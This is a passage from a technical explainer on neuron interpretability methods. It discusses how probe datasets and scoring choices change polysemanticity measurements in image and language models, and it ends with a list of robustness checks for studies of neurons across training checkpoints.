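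If a concept is missing from the probe dataset, the score can't show whether a neuron responds to it. A neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars looks monosemantic on a dataset without boars. If it stops responding to lipstick during training but still responds to boars, it looks dead.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of dataset matters. It used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a ResNet18 that recognises places, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons.

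| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | Overlap in ADE20k | Overlap in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |

Some of these neurons may be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different feature. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron's overlap with the concept from the other dataset was usually below 0.04, Network Dissection's threshold for a detector. Raising the threshold to 0.05 would leave neurons 257 and 384 without a label in ADE20k.

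Some concepts are much more common in one dataset than in another. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. A method that always takes a neuron's strongest responses will find plenty of dogs in Pascal, but in ADE20k it may have to include other things. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose images resemble the network's training data. For a checkpoint study, images held out from the training dataset are a good choice, because they have the right mixture of concepts and the network can't have memorised them.

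The ResNet-50 study with the null-calibrated index departed from this advice by using Tiny ImageNet, which covers only 200 of the network's 1,000 classes and has small images that the researchers had to enlarge. A neuron that detects fine texture might respond weakly to an enlarged image because the texture is missing. If such neurons develop during training, the probe could miss them.

A probe dataset that matches the training data can still miss changes in what a neuron recognises. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that might recognise planes in general or only planes in the sky. If every plane in the probe dataset is in the sky, a neuron could change from one to the other during training without its score changing. Pictures of planes on the ground would reveal the difference.

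Language models have similar problems. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's final layer. Within one dataset, a neuron's sentences could seem to share a simple concept, but the pattern wasn't consistent across datasets. The paper recommends testing any interpretation on several datasets.

Haider and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B also vary with the dataset, even though they didn't train the model further, so its weights were the same each time. They compared the distributions of neurons' activations for pairs of classes. The distributions overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of comparisons on a dataset of emotions, 28% on AG-News and 24% on encyclopedia topics. The neurons would therefore seem better at separating concepts in a test that used only encyclopedia topics. The difference could simply mean that emotions are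 harder to tell apart than topics.

### Scores that disagree

By the null-calibrated index, neurons in ResNet-50's layer4 are more polysemantic than those in layer3. The median index in layer4 is higher than the index of three quarters of the neurons in layer3. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) generally increases with depth across 835 image networks. The correlation between depth and average MIS was about 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers, but they calculated it from averages over groups of layers, so the relationship for individual layers is weaker. In the ResNet-50s that Ranadive and colleagues trained, neurons in the last group of layers were more class-selective than those in the group before, with a class selectivity index of about 0.7 compared with 0.4.

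These results don't necessarily contradict one another. The MIS starts high, falls over the first fifth of a network's layers, rises steadily and then drops in the last tenth. Layer4 contains the last three of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, or roughly the last fifth, so it includes part of this drop. The published curve also combines hundreds of networks, and a single ResNet-50 might follow a different curve.

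The scores also measure different properties. A layer4 neuron that responds to dog faces and car wheels may have a high polysemanticity index because its images form two distinct clusters that match class labels and are easy to name. It could also have a high MIS if the images that activate it least look nothing like dogs or cars. A layer3 neuron that responds to several unrelated textures may have a low index, because textures occur in many classes and are harder to name, yet it could respond to more unrelated features than the layer4 neuron. The difference between the layers may therefore come partly from how the index combines $Q$ and $D$ with $S$.

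As a network learns to distinguish classes during training, its neurons' clusters should match the class labels better. So $\hat{Q}$ and the index would probably rise too, even if each neuron still responded to the same number of features.

In another example of disagreement, Bağcı and colleagues compared the original neurons of the image model DINOv2 with the units produced by 11 decomposition methods, including their own, DUNE. They measured clarity and two-cluster polysemanticity, and asked three vision-language models which of two units had the more coherent images. The table shows results for the original neurons and three of the decompositions. Semi-NMF is a form of matrix factorisation, and JumpReLU is a type of sparse autoencoder.

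| Units | Clarity (higher is better) | Polysemanticity (lower is better) | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 59.9 | 23.5 | 43% |
| Semi-NMF | 55.9 | 21.7 | 78% |
| JumpReLU | 53.5 | 20.0 | 27% |
| DUNE | 68.0 | 15.1 | 67% |

DUNE scores better than the original neurons on all three measures. Semi-NMF's units won more comparisons than those of any other method, but their clarity is lower than that of the original neurons. The number of images may explain part of this, since the vision-language models were given each unit's top 9 images and the clarity score used 30. JumpReLU won the fewest comparisons and had the lowest clarity, but its polysemanticity score was better than that of the original neurons. One would expect this if many of its units respond to a jumble of images, because the two clusters would then be similar mixtures.

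### Robustness checks for a checkpoint study

Most of these checks don't require running the network again. The activations of 2,048 neurons on 50,000 images take up about 0.2 gigabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per number, so researchers can store them and repeat the analysis with different settings. Three example counts, two embedding models and two probe datasets give 12 curves. If 11 fall, the trend probably doesn't depend on these choices, but if seven fall and five rise, researchers shouldn't present the average as the main result.

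1. Choose the main score and its settings before looking at the curve, and publish the curves for the other settings too.
2. Plot threshold counts over a range of thresholds, such as 10% to 50% of each neuron's largest response, along with at least one fixed threshold.
3. In a ReLU network, multiply each neuron's incoming weights and bias by a random positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The network's output won't change, so the score shouldn't either.
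4. Recalculate the null baseline at every checkpoint, using random examples for gallery scores and shuffled labels for class scores. Include the untrained network. Check that the randomisation really destroys the structure that the score measures.
5. Score each neuron with 10, 50 and 200 examples, and also with examples from the middle of its activation range.
6. Allow the number of clusters to vary, with one cluster as a possible answer, and report clarity alongside any two-cluster score.
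7. Use two embedding models that were trained differently, and adjust for the average similarity of random pairs in each.
8. Use one probe dataset held out from the training data and one from another source. Count how many examples of each known concept they contain.
9. Repeat class-based scores with detailed and merged labels. For text, check whether a neuron's top examples simply share a word, as Ait Hou and Hwa recommend.
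10. Create artificial polysemantic neurons by rescaling the activations of two clear neurons to the same range and adding them together. The score should rise at early and late checkpoints alike. Then combine six neurons and check that it doesn't fall.
11. Draw new random samples of probe images to estimate the measurement error, and train the network with several random seeds to find out how much the curve varies between runs. A change smaller than either kind of variation isn't good evidence of a trend.
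12. Show the distribution of scores in each layer as well as the mean, with separate results for the neurons that are alive at every checkpoint.
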